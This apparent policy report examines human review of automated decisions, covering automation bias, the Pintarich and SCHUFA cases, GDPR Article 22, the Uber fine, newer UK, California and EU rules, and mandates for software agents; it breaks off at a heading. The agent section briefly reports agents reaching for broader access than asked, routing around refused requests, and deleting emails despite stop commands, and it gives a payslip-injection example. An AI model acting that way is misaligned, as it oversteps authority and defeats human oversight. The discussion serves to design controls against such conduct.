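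Newer results vary with how people and AI work together. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists declined to recall 301 (61%) of the first 490 women whom the software had placed in its top risk group, but AI-supported screening still found more cancers than standard screening. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people too often overruled the AI when it was confident and right.

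Most randomised trials of algorithmic assistance also do not address the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they get used to the algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 such trials, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 did.

They separate four effects, which I illustrate here with invented figures for the benefits office. Suppose that, six months from now, caseworkers would decide 80% of claims correctly if they had never used the software, 88% if they were using it for the first time, 83% if they had used it all along, and 76% if they had used it for six months and then lost it.

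| Effect | Comparison | Result in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | +8 |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | −5 |
| Global | Long use against no use | +3 |
| Skilling | Software withdrawn after long use against no use | −4 |

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. A one-day experiment would find the 8-point gain but miss both the later decline and the loss of skill. The decline could come from growing trust in wrong outputs or growing impatience with right ones, so the office would still have to examine which drafts people overruled. Habituation can also be positive if people learn when the software is reliable.

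Randomising by case, as in Wisconsin, also means that the same judge decides some cases with the tool and others without it, so what the judge learns from the tool may affect the decisions meant to show unaided judgement. An earlier analysis of the Wisconsin trial looked for such an effect and found none, but the test may have been too weak to detect one. Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning reviewers rather than cases. Some reviewers would always have the algorithm, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it on staggered dates. This would make the estimates less precise, and an office with ten caseworkers would have very few people in each group.

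### Making review more than a signature

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other designs that made people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. The 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. They were less likely to follow wrong suggestions under these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. The office can also compare a caseworker's first judgement with the final decision to see when the software changed the caseworker's mind and whether the change was for the better.

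Another remedy is to require reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. Caseworkers who have to write a paragraph to overrule a draft but can accept it with one click have an incentive to accept it. A useful reason would mention something in the file, such as the date of the latest payslip, because a stock phrase is as easy to add as a signature. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Some laboratory research has found less automation bias when people have to account for the accuracy of their decisions.

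Accountability can also backfire if it covers only one kind of mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct hardly changed. Unlike a release that goes wrong, an unnecessary detention rarely ends up in the news. If the benefits office asked for explanations only when an award turned out to be too generous, its caseworkers would have a similar reason to sign refusals.

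Neither remedy works unless reviewers have enough time. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The benefits office would need about 333 more hours a month to read the 500 refusals that caseworkers now sign unopened. Each caseworker has 100 hours a month for examining claims, so the office would have to hire four more. It would also have to avoid counting the extra hours against caseworkers' targets for letters sent. Extra hours alone will not make a caseworker a good reviewer, but the office cannot tell who reviews well until caseworkers have enough time to review.

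The office can measure review directly by adding test cases with known errors to the queue. Some tests should be correct drafts that look odd, or a caseworker who overrules everything will get a perfect score. Tests may also keep caseworkers alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), found that people missed about 30% of targets when only 1% of images contained one, but 7% when half did. Caseworkers who almost never see an error may likewise be more likely to miss one.

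A few tests are not enough to judge a caseworker. If a caseworker catches 9 errors out of 20, the estimated rate is 45%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 67%. With 200 tests across the whole team, the margin shrinks to about 7 points either way. Tests also find only the kinds of error somebody thought to include. To learn whether caseworkers would help someone like the cleaner, the office would have to plant claims from people whose hours had just been cut.

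### Allowing overrides only with proof

These remedies all try to improve the reviewer's judgement, but an organisation could instead limit what a reviewer may change. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested a rule that let a reviewer replace a proposal only by proving that the proposal broke a binding requirement and that the replacement did not. The reviewers were two language models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and no people took part.

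In one set of 96 tasks, reviewers checked a proposed choice among seven policies. The chosen policy had to protect one party from too bad an outcome and, subject to that, do as well as possible for everyone. Some of the proposals Ali gave the reviewers were correct, some broke the protection requirement, and some met it but were not the best available. Each review then went through two procedures, one that accepted any recommendation and one that checked the proof against the data.

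With unrestricted authority, each model spoiled 85 of the 96 correct proposals. The proof requirement saved all of them, and it did not reduce the number of violations that the reviewers turned into the best policy. It also blocked every improvement to proposals that already met the requirement. The loss was small here, because one model found the best policy in only two of those cases and the other in six. In a second set of tasks about choosing public projects, the reviewers were much better at finding improvements. With the proof requirement, the share of such proposals that ended up as the best choice fell by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 87.5 for Mistral.

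A rule that forbids changes to compliant proposals necessarily protects good proposals but also preserves mediocre ones. In the experiment, how much each effect mattered depended on the reviewer and on how many proposals were correct to begin with. Giving the models explicit options to keep, replace or escalate a proposal was not a reliable substitute for this rule. Neither model ever escalated. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals but also let through 19 of 48 violations, while Mistral replaced every correct proposal.

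People might respond differently from small language models. Some caseworkers would search harder for evidence if they needed it to overrule a draft, and others would stop trying. For the cleaner, the result would depend on what the office accepted as proof. Her payslips show her hours have been cut, but they would not help if the office checked them against the three-month earnings record that led to the refusal.

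## When the law requires a person to decide

So far the benefits office has chosen how much its caseworkers decide, but the law often limits that choice. Public law determines who may exercise a power that a statute gives to a minister or an official. Data protection and employment law require a person to take part in some decisions that seriously affect someone, whether a ministry or a company makes them. In both fields, judges and legislators have had to distinguish a person who decides from one who merely signs, and they have not agreed on how to do so.

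### Acting in a minister's name

Statutes often give ministers powers that they will never use in person. *The Carltona principle and the Supreme Court judgment in R v Adams* (Fegan, 2020) explains that ordinarily only the authority given a discretionary power may exercise it. English law treats ministers differently, because an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. This principle comes from a wartime case, Carltona v Commissioners of Works (1943). A company challenged the requisitioning of its factory because a civil servant had made the decision, although the law gave the power to a minister, the First Commissioner of Works. According to *The grounds of challenge*, a textbook chapter, the Court of Appeal rejected this argument because a minister has too many functions to perform them all personally. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* quotes Lord Greene's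 explanation that "responsible officials of the department" normally exercise a minister's powers.

Lawyers do not regard an official's use of a minister's power as delegation, because the official decides as the minister, and the minister answers to Parliament for the result. Some powers are too serious for this arrangement. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that a 1973 order detaining the Irish republican Gerry Adams without trial was invalid, because a junior minister had made it and the law required the Secretary of State to consider the case personally.

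Software fits the doctrine badly because it is not a responsible official. A minister cannot question it about a decision or discipline it for a bad one. A department could call software a tool, like a typewriter, when it carries out a decision an official has made. But nobody in the benefits office had reached any view about the cleaner before the model scored her claim. The director had approved a threshold for everyone, and the caseworker signed the refusal without opening her file. Carltona makes an official's decision count as the minister's, but an official must have made one.

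A legislature can fill this gap by statute, as Germany did in section 35a. In Australia, the Business Names Registration Act 2011 allows computer programs to make decisions that count as the agency's own. Without such a law, a court may have to decide whether the computer's output was a decision at all.

### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

The Federal Court of Australia considered that question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement for $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, which the law allowed if, for example, special circumstances made it fair. The request went to Mr Celantano, an official in Hobart, who had legal authority to grant it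 but wrongly believed that he needed a senior colleague's approval to cancel more than $75,000.

After speaking to Pintarich and the accountant, Celantano typed some details into one of the office's hundreds of template letters. A computer system generated the letter and sent it from another location. Celantano never read it. The letter said the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included interest. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter in lending him the money, and he paid on time.

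Celantano had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. In May 2016 the office cancelled only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the letter had already cancelled nearly all of it, and that the office could not use the same power twice.

All three judges agreed that, on its natural reading, the letter accepted the lump sum in full settlement, but Pintarich lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay, but not about the interest, so there was no decision to cancel it. They accepted that this might seem unfair and might make official letters less dependable, but they expected such cases to be rare and said that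 an agency would usually need evidence to disown its own letter. They also acknowledged that their test might not suit every legal issue.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, agreed that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought that this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have considered whether the official acted within the agency's normal practices, and whether people in general would understand the result as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter, received it back with an error and signed it without checking, it would still have been a decision, and Kerr saw no difference when a template introduced the error. Otherwise an agency could disown its letters by pointing to what an official had privately thought. The bank might also have lent money that it would otherwise have refused to lend. *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High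 Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that the High Court declined to hear an appeal in October 2018.

The majority's approach protects public money from a software error. Kerr's approach would still have left the tax office a remedy, because a court can set aside a decision that rests on a serious legal mistake, but it had chosen not to argue that its letter was such a decision.

For the benefits office, the two approaches give different results. On Kerr's test, the letter refusing the cleaner's claim is plainly a decision, since sending refusals is the office's normal business and anyone would read the letter as a decision. On the majority's test, the caseworker arguably concluded only that a batch of letters should go out, and reached no conclusion about the cleaner's earnings, so the claim would still be undecided. That might help the cleaner, unless the appeal body can hear appeals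 only against decisions. The office could answer that its caseworker, unlike Celantano, intended the outcome in the letter.

The 8,000 people with awards have more to fear from the majority's test. If the software overpaid one of them, the claimant might spend the money and later hear from the office that nobody had decided to make the award. The office would hold the evidence about what the caseworker was thinking.

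### The duty to inquire

Even if signing counts as a decision, the decision may be unlawful because the official did not find out enough before making it. Under English law, decision makers must ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it. This duty comes from a 1970s dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council over school reorganisation.

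Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies the duty to councils that use AI. The law firm warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where its key data came from, or whether they are relevant and of good quality. The same argument would apply to an official who signs whatever a system recommends, because a signature alone does not show that the official inquired into anything.

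This suits the cleaner's case better than a dispute about mental processes, because she need not prove what the caseworker was thinking. She need only show that the office relied on three months of earnings when it could easily have asked whether her hours had changed. But the duty is only to take reasonable steps, and courts generally let an authority judge how much inquiry is enough unless its judgement is irrational. The office could argue that a complete official record is a sensible source when it handles 10,000 claims a month. That argument would be much weaker if her payslips were already in the file and nobody had opened it. If she won, the office would usually have to decide her claim again, and it might still refuse her after considering it properly.

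### Article 22 of the GDPR, clause by clause

The public-law rules cover automated decisions only because they cover every official decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, deals with automation directly and binds companies as well as public bodies.

Its first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, in which software evaluates someone's characteristics or behaviour. EU judges and regulators treat this right as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they have never objected.

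Granting or refusing a benefit has a legal effect, so whether the article covers the office's decisions depends on the word "solely". LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) reports that EU guidelines suggest a decision is still solely automated unless the human involvement is meaningful and more than a token gesture. On that view, a caseworker's signature is not enough to take a letter outside the article, which covers the cleaner's refusal, the 499 others that went out unread and the 8,000 awards that caseworkers sign in batches.

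The second paragraph allows such decisions in three situations: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them and lays down suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. The benefits office would need such a law. Consent is a poor basis for a public authority, since someone who needs the money for rent is hardly free to refuse.

The third paragraph covers decisions based on a contract or consent. The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the automation, that law must provide the safeguards instead, so the cleaner's protection would depend on what her legislature had written.

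The fourth paragraph allows automated decisions to use especially sensitive data, such as health records, only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. A model used to decide disability claims from medical files would have to meet this further condition.

Article 22 remains in force in the EU, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, while the United Kingdom has repealed its own version. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording that would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

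### When the score is the decision

Article 22 left a gap where one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a consumer who was refused credit because of such a score. He asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind it and to erase his data, but the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the lending decision.

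The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the point in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the consumer might get an explanation from neither company, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would not have made a decision. The court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. As Michalsons notes, the case then went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to consider whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

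The European court's approach is nearly the opposite of the Australian majority's. The majority considered whether the letter reflected a conclusion reached by a person, while the European court considered how the score affected the consumer. The European approach also places Article 22 duties on whoever calculates the score, who may never deal with the person concerned.

The court set no percentage for how often others must follow a score before the score itself counts as the decision. Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers overturn 300 of the 1,500 draft refusals they examine each month. The office would still refuse 1,700 of the 2,000 people whose scores reached the threshold, or 85%, which may or may not be "almost all". It would refuse all 500 people whose files nobody opens. The cleaner would have a strong argument that her score of 74 was the decision, particularly if an outside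 firm calculated it. If the office ran the model itself, she would need the ruling less, because the same organisation would be responsible for both the score and the refusal.

### The Uber fine

In the largest case to date under Article 22, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts without any person taking part. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of EU data protection authorities, reports that drivers temporarily lost access to their accounts if the software suspected fraud or their customer ratings were too low, and lost it permanently if the ratings stayed low. They could not earn through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

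The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022. It became known when 171 French drivers complained to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which took the case to France's data protection authority. The AP investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them.

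In *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, Stanciuc (2026) gives two examples of suspected fraud that the software flagged: taking unnecessary detours to raise fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them. A person might have found an innocent reason for either, such as a closed road. Uber responded that the suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. This disputes the AP's finding about permanent deactivation, but Uber does not mention anyone reviewing the fraud suspensions before they took effect.

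The AP announced a fine of €824,990,000 on 21 August 2026. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of €44.5 billion, and that the legal maximum is 4%. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at these decisions first. The AP says Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

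If the AP's reasoning is upheld on appeal, a temporary measure can be significant enough for Article 22 when it stops someone's income. This matters for the benefits office, whose payment system can stop money automatically. If the office suspended an existing benefit whenever software flagged possible fraud, and a caseworker reviewed the case only afterwards, it would be in much the same position as Uber. The case gives less guidance on the cleaner's refusal, because the AP did not have to decide how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated.

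### Newer rules in Britain, California and the EU

Three newer laws differ on whether a person must decide. The UK has made it easier to use automated decision-making but guarantees ways to challenge the decisions. California requires a person to confirm certain decisions about workers. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee certain systems, whether a person or the system makes the final decision.

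| Rule | What triggers it | What a person must do | What the affected person gets | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene if the affected person asks | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest | 5 February 2026 |
| California, SB 947 | An employer relies primarily on software output to discipline or dismiss someone | Corroborate the output before the employer uses it | A notice with the decision and, on request, a description of their own data | 1 July 2027 |
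| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk AI system is in use, even if a person decides | Be able to understand, monitor, override and stop the system | No individual remedy in Article 14 itself | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |

**The United Kingdom.** The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four new articles. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, and notes that it does not apply to earlier decisions. *Rights of the data subject* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The law still bans most solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data. With Parliament's approval, ministers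 can also make regulations that define which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement, so the government could narrow or widen the test without a new act.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, makes the test more concrete in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, a reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, and have the training to understand the system and the authority to change the outcome. The ICO expects this for every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May 2026.

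One of the draft's examples is software that profiles people to decide whether they get a benefit and how much. By these criteria, a person is meaningfully involved in at most the 1,500 refusals that the office's caseworkers examine, so the office would owe the safeguards to the other 8,500 people. The cleaner could lawfully receive an automated refusal, but the office would have to tell her about it, let her send in her payslips and, if she asked, have a person look at the decision. This would probably correct the mistake, although she would go without the money in the meantime and would have to know to ask.

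The same act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives a person no opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The benefits office would pass that test for all 10,000 letters, because a caseworker always has the opportunity to object, even without the time to use it.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, had said it would be the first such law in the United States (California Senate, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate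 the decision, and may not use the system's output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The statute allows the reviewer to use other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, but does not require it. The reviewer may instead use the data that produced the output. If the benefits office followed that rule for claims, a caseworker could confirm the refusal of the cleaner's claim by checking it against the same three-month earnings record.

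SB 947 does not cover benefit claims, but it does cover public bodies as employers. It would apply to the office if the office were in California and used software to dismiss caseworkers who signed too few letters. A dismissed employee would receive a written notice but could not sue under the act, which only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Once the authorities show that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps investigators considerably, because the employer holds most of the evidence about how carefully anyone reviewed the decision.

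Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

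These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess credit or job applicants. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

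Article 14 applies whether or not a person signs the decision, so the benefits office would have to arrange proper oversight even if caseworkers read every file. But the article requires that people be able to oversee the system, and does not generally require anyone to examine each case. The office could appoint a well-trained supervisor with the power to stop the model and still send the cleaner a refusal that no one there had read. The office would also still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

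### Do these laws invite token signatures?

Any law that applies only when no person is involved gives organisations a reason to add one with as little effort as possible. In the benefits office, properly examining the 8,500 unread claims would take about 5,670 hours a month, while signing them would take very little time. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) makes this objection to the California law. It uses Ben Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for processes in which people only rubber-stamp the output. It also cites Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame when the system fails. If the cleaner's refusal became a scandal, the office could blame the caseworker who signed it, even though the director had never given the caseworker enough time to read it.

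In a report published on 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that putting a person in the loop does not by itself make human involvement meaningful (Crick, 2026). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available. The committee's recommendations are not law, and its standard of independence would be difficult to meet when reviewers see the software's draft before they open the file.

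A regulator can check whether the person who signed a decision really controlled it. The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta argues that the person who signed may not be the one who had control (presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability*, 2026). She proposes to test control by whether the person had the relevant information, understood how the system worked, had a real chance to contradict it and could intervene effectively. She developed these conditions for civil claims in Spain and France, but a regulator could check most of them too.

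Time is easier to check than authority or competence. The office's caseworkers have an average of six minutes for each letter, but a proper examination takes 40. An inspector with a staff list and a count of letters could therefore establish, without interviewing anyone, that most claims had no proper review. To check authority, the inspector could find out whether caseworkers can change an outcome without a manager's consent, and what happened to those who did. Competence takes more work to check, such as planting known errors in the queue.

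Regulators have begun to check whether people are really involved in decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO found that many who automate recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, often without realising it. Applying the test can therefore reveal token involvement, but speaking to 30 employers is far from routine inspection. Enforcement can also be slow. Uber was fined four years after the conduct ended, and the money does not go to the drivers who lost income.

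A good score for competence, authority and time does not guarantee a good review either, since trained judges with full power to overrule an algorithm often made its results worse. A caseworker could spend 40 minutes on the cleaner's claim, have every right to reverse the refusal, and still confirm it after reading only the tax record. In its draft, the ICO partly deals with this by expecting reviewers to consider the relevant data, but it ties those data to the factors "on which the decision was based", which in the cleaner's case were three months of earnings. To protect her, an inspector would also have to find out whether caseworkers could see her payslips and whether anyone expected them to look.

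## Delegating authority to software agents

The legal tests for human involvement depend on identifying a person who made the decision. That person is harder to identify when the software is an agent, because an agent takes a series of actions and chooses each one based on the last. The benefits office's scoring model produces only one number per claim. An agent handling a claim might open the payslips, compare them with the tax record, write to the employer, work out what the office owes, pay it and send a letter. It might also pass part of the work to another agent.

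The director can set a threshold before any claim arrives, but cannot approve steps that nobody can predict. Checking each step separately isn't enough either, because an agent allowed to read bank details and send emails could email those details to a stranger. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes a system, Bounded Agents, that keeps a history of each session to reject forbidden combinations of actions.

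### Ability, access and authority

An agent has the ability to do a task if it can do the task well enough, access if its accounts and passwords let it, and authority if its principal has given it the right. People often confuse the three. The office's agent may be able to write a convincing refusal letter, and its database account may let it edit every claim, but neither gives it the authority to refuse a claim.

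Problems arise when an agent has access to more than it is authorized to use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company, which develops the Claude models. Someone asked a coding agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account. An automated check stopped it. Outsiders can exploit the same gap between access and authority by tricking an agent into misusing its valid credentials, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. For example, someone might hide an instruction in a payslip to make the office's agent change the claimant's bank account number.

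Agents can also go beyond their task while staying within their permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the intended boundary.

A written instruction does not close these gaps. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Developers therefore add technical controls. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that a sandbox limits where the company's coding agent can write files and whether it can reach the network, while a separate approval policy sets when the agent must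 ask for permission.

### A mandate for small claims

A mandate is a record of what a software agent may do, for whom, within which limits and until when. Suppose the office wants an agent to settle small claims for arrears from people it has underpaid because their earnings record was out of date. The director might write this mandate:

| Term | What the office's mandate says |
|---|---|
| Principal | The director, who remains answerable for every payment |
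| Agent | The settlement agent, version 3, with the settings the director approved |
| Permitted acts | Read the claim, payslips and tax record; calculate arrears; pay them. It may not refuse a claim or demand money back |
| Affected parties | Claimants who already receive the benefit and have asked for a correction |
| Money limit | €300 per claim and €20,000 a month in total |
| Expiry | After three months |
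| When to ask a person | The amount is over the limit, documents conflict, or the claimant disputes the result |
| Sub-delegation | A named document agent may read the payslips on one claim for one hour, and may not pass them on |
| Revocation | The director or the duty supervisor may withdraw the mandate at any time, which stops unpaid claims and ends the document agent's access |

A warehouse worker asks for €180. His payslips and tax record show the same date for the change in his hours, so the agent pays him and sends a letter explaining the calculation. Because no caseworker takes part, the office must give him any safeguards the law requires for automated decisions.

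The cleaner asks for the €400 she would have received last month. This is over the limit, and she doesn't yet receive the benefit because the office refused her claim. The agent may collect her payslips and prepare a calculation, but a caseworker has to decide. The limit applies to each claim rather than each payment, so the agent cannot pay her €300 today and €100 tomorrow.

A cook asks for €240 and sends payslips in Portuguese. The agent passes them to the document agent, which another firm supplies, and gets back a table of monthly earnings. It then calculates the arrears and pays her.

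### Passing authority on and taking it back

The document agent needs to read the cook's payslips, but it doesn't need to see her medical file or pay anyone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, would require an agent that delegates a task to pass on only the permissions the task needs, which it calls privilege attenuation.

If a sub-agent could act with more authority than its delegator, the delegator could exceed its limits by delegating. The settlement agent, which has a €300 limit, could get around it by asking a payment agent with a €5,000 limit to pay the cleaner. The payment agent may have good reason to hold the higher limit when it works for the finance team. When it works for the settlement agent, the stricter version of each term should apply: the lower limit, the earlier expiry, and only the acts that appear in both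 mandates.

Credentials can enforce some limits on delegated authority. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, cryptography can stop further delegation from adding permissions, but a model may have chosen the original scope. If that scope is too wide, the credential will still enforce it.

When a total spending limit covers several agents, their payments must be deducted from one shared balance. If the settlement agent gave two payment agents the full €20,000 each, they could spend €40,000 together while each stayed within its limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves each amount against both the per-transaction and total limits before issuing a single-use credential. The protocol checks software agents and human staff against the same record of authority.

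The right to delegate is also separate from the right to act. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent may do its own task well without knowing enough to judge whether another agent is trustworthy. The director therefore names the document agent in the mandate, so the settlement agent doesn't have to choose one.

Revocation is harder when agents serve several principals. Suppose the appeals team also uses the document agent, and the director withdraws the settlement agent's mandate. *VERA* (2026) treats the delegations as a network, G, and the withdrawn links as R. The agents that lose authority are

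reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)

which means those that authority could reach before the withdrawal but cannot reach afterwards. The document agent is still reachable through the appeals team, so it can go on working for them, but it should lose access to the cook's payslips. The rule works when any one source of authority is enough. A payment that needs two approvals would need a different rule, and use at production scale remains untested.

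The office may also want to suspend an agent before deciding whether to dismiss it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the full authority delegated to an agent from the part it may currently use. If the settlement agent began paying odd amounts, the office could freeze payments by that agent and any agent working for it, while leaving their mandates in place during an investigation.

### Who answers for the second agent's mistake

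If the document agent mistook the cook's net pay for her gross pay, her earnings would look lower than they were, and the office would pay her €240 instead of the €90 it owed her.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility follow the chain of contracts. Under their scheme, whoever accepts a task answers for all of it, including any part they delegate, and then seeks compensation from the subcontractor. Each agent checks the one directly below it and sends a signed report upwards, because the original principal usually can't inspect agents further down.

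Software cannot pay compensation or be dismissed, so a person or organisation must be accountable for each link in the chain of delegation. The director answers to the ministry and the cook for the wrong payment, and the document agent's supplier answers to the office under their contract. If that contract excludes liability for misread documents, the office bears the loss or tries to recover the money from a claimant who did nothing wrong.

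For longer delegation chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. If the document agent's supplier wanted to use an outside translation service, it would have to accept full liability for the translation or ask the office for new authority.

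Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by acts it never authorised if an outsider reasonably believed the agent was allowed to do them. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, say it is uncertain how courts will apply such doctrines to AI agents, but cite a dispute in which Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its digital infrastructure. Public bodies have sometimes succeeded with similar arguments, as the Australian tax office did when it disowned a letter it had sent to Pintarich.

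### Proving whom an agent works for

Before paying, the settlement agent might ask the cook's employer to confirm her wages. The employer then needs to know that the request really comes from the office, and that the agent may make it. South and colleagues would extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, by using three digital tokens:

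- The user's ID token identifies the person who is delegating.
- The agent's ID token identifies the software and can list its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, links the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires or how to check whether the user has revoked it.

The employer's system would verify the tokens before releasing any data. Listing an agent's limitations also helps. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The agent cannot process a specialist's video, so it bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning. If the limitation had been listed, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

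South and colleagues would also have a language model translate the user's plain-language limits into formal rules, which the user checks and ordinary software enforces. They combine the two because plain language is good for describing tasks but too ambiguous to enforce, while formal rules are good for listing files and databases. The director might write "let it see what it needs to correct a claim, but no medical files" and get back a list of permitted folders. When one agent passes work to another, the second would restate its permissions as formal rules for its own system, and the first agent or the user would approve them.

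The director could still miss a mistake in a long list, and a company that verifies every token could track what the agent does. South and colleagues present a design but do not test whether models translate permissions accurately or whether users notice errors.

### How much autonomy to grant

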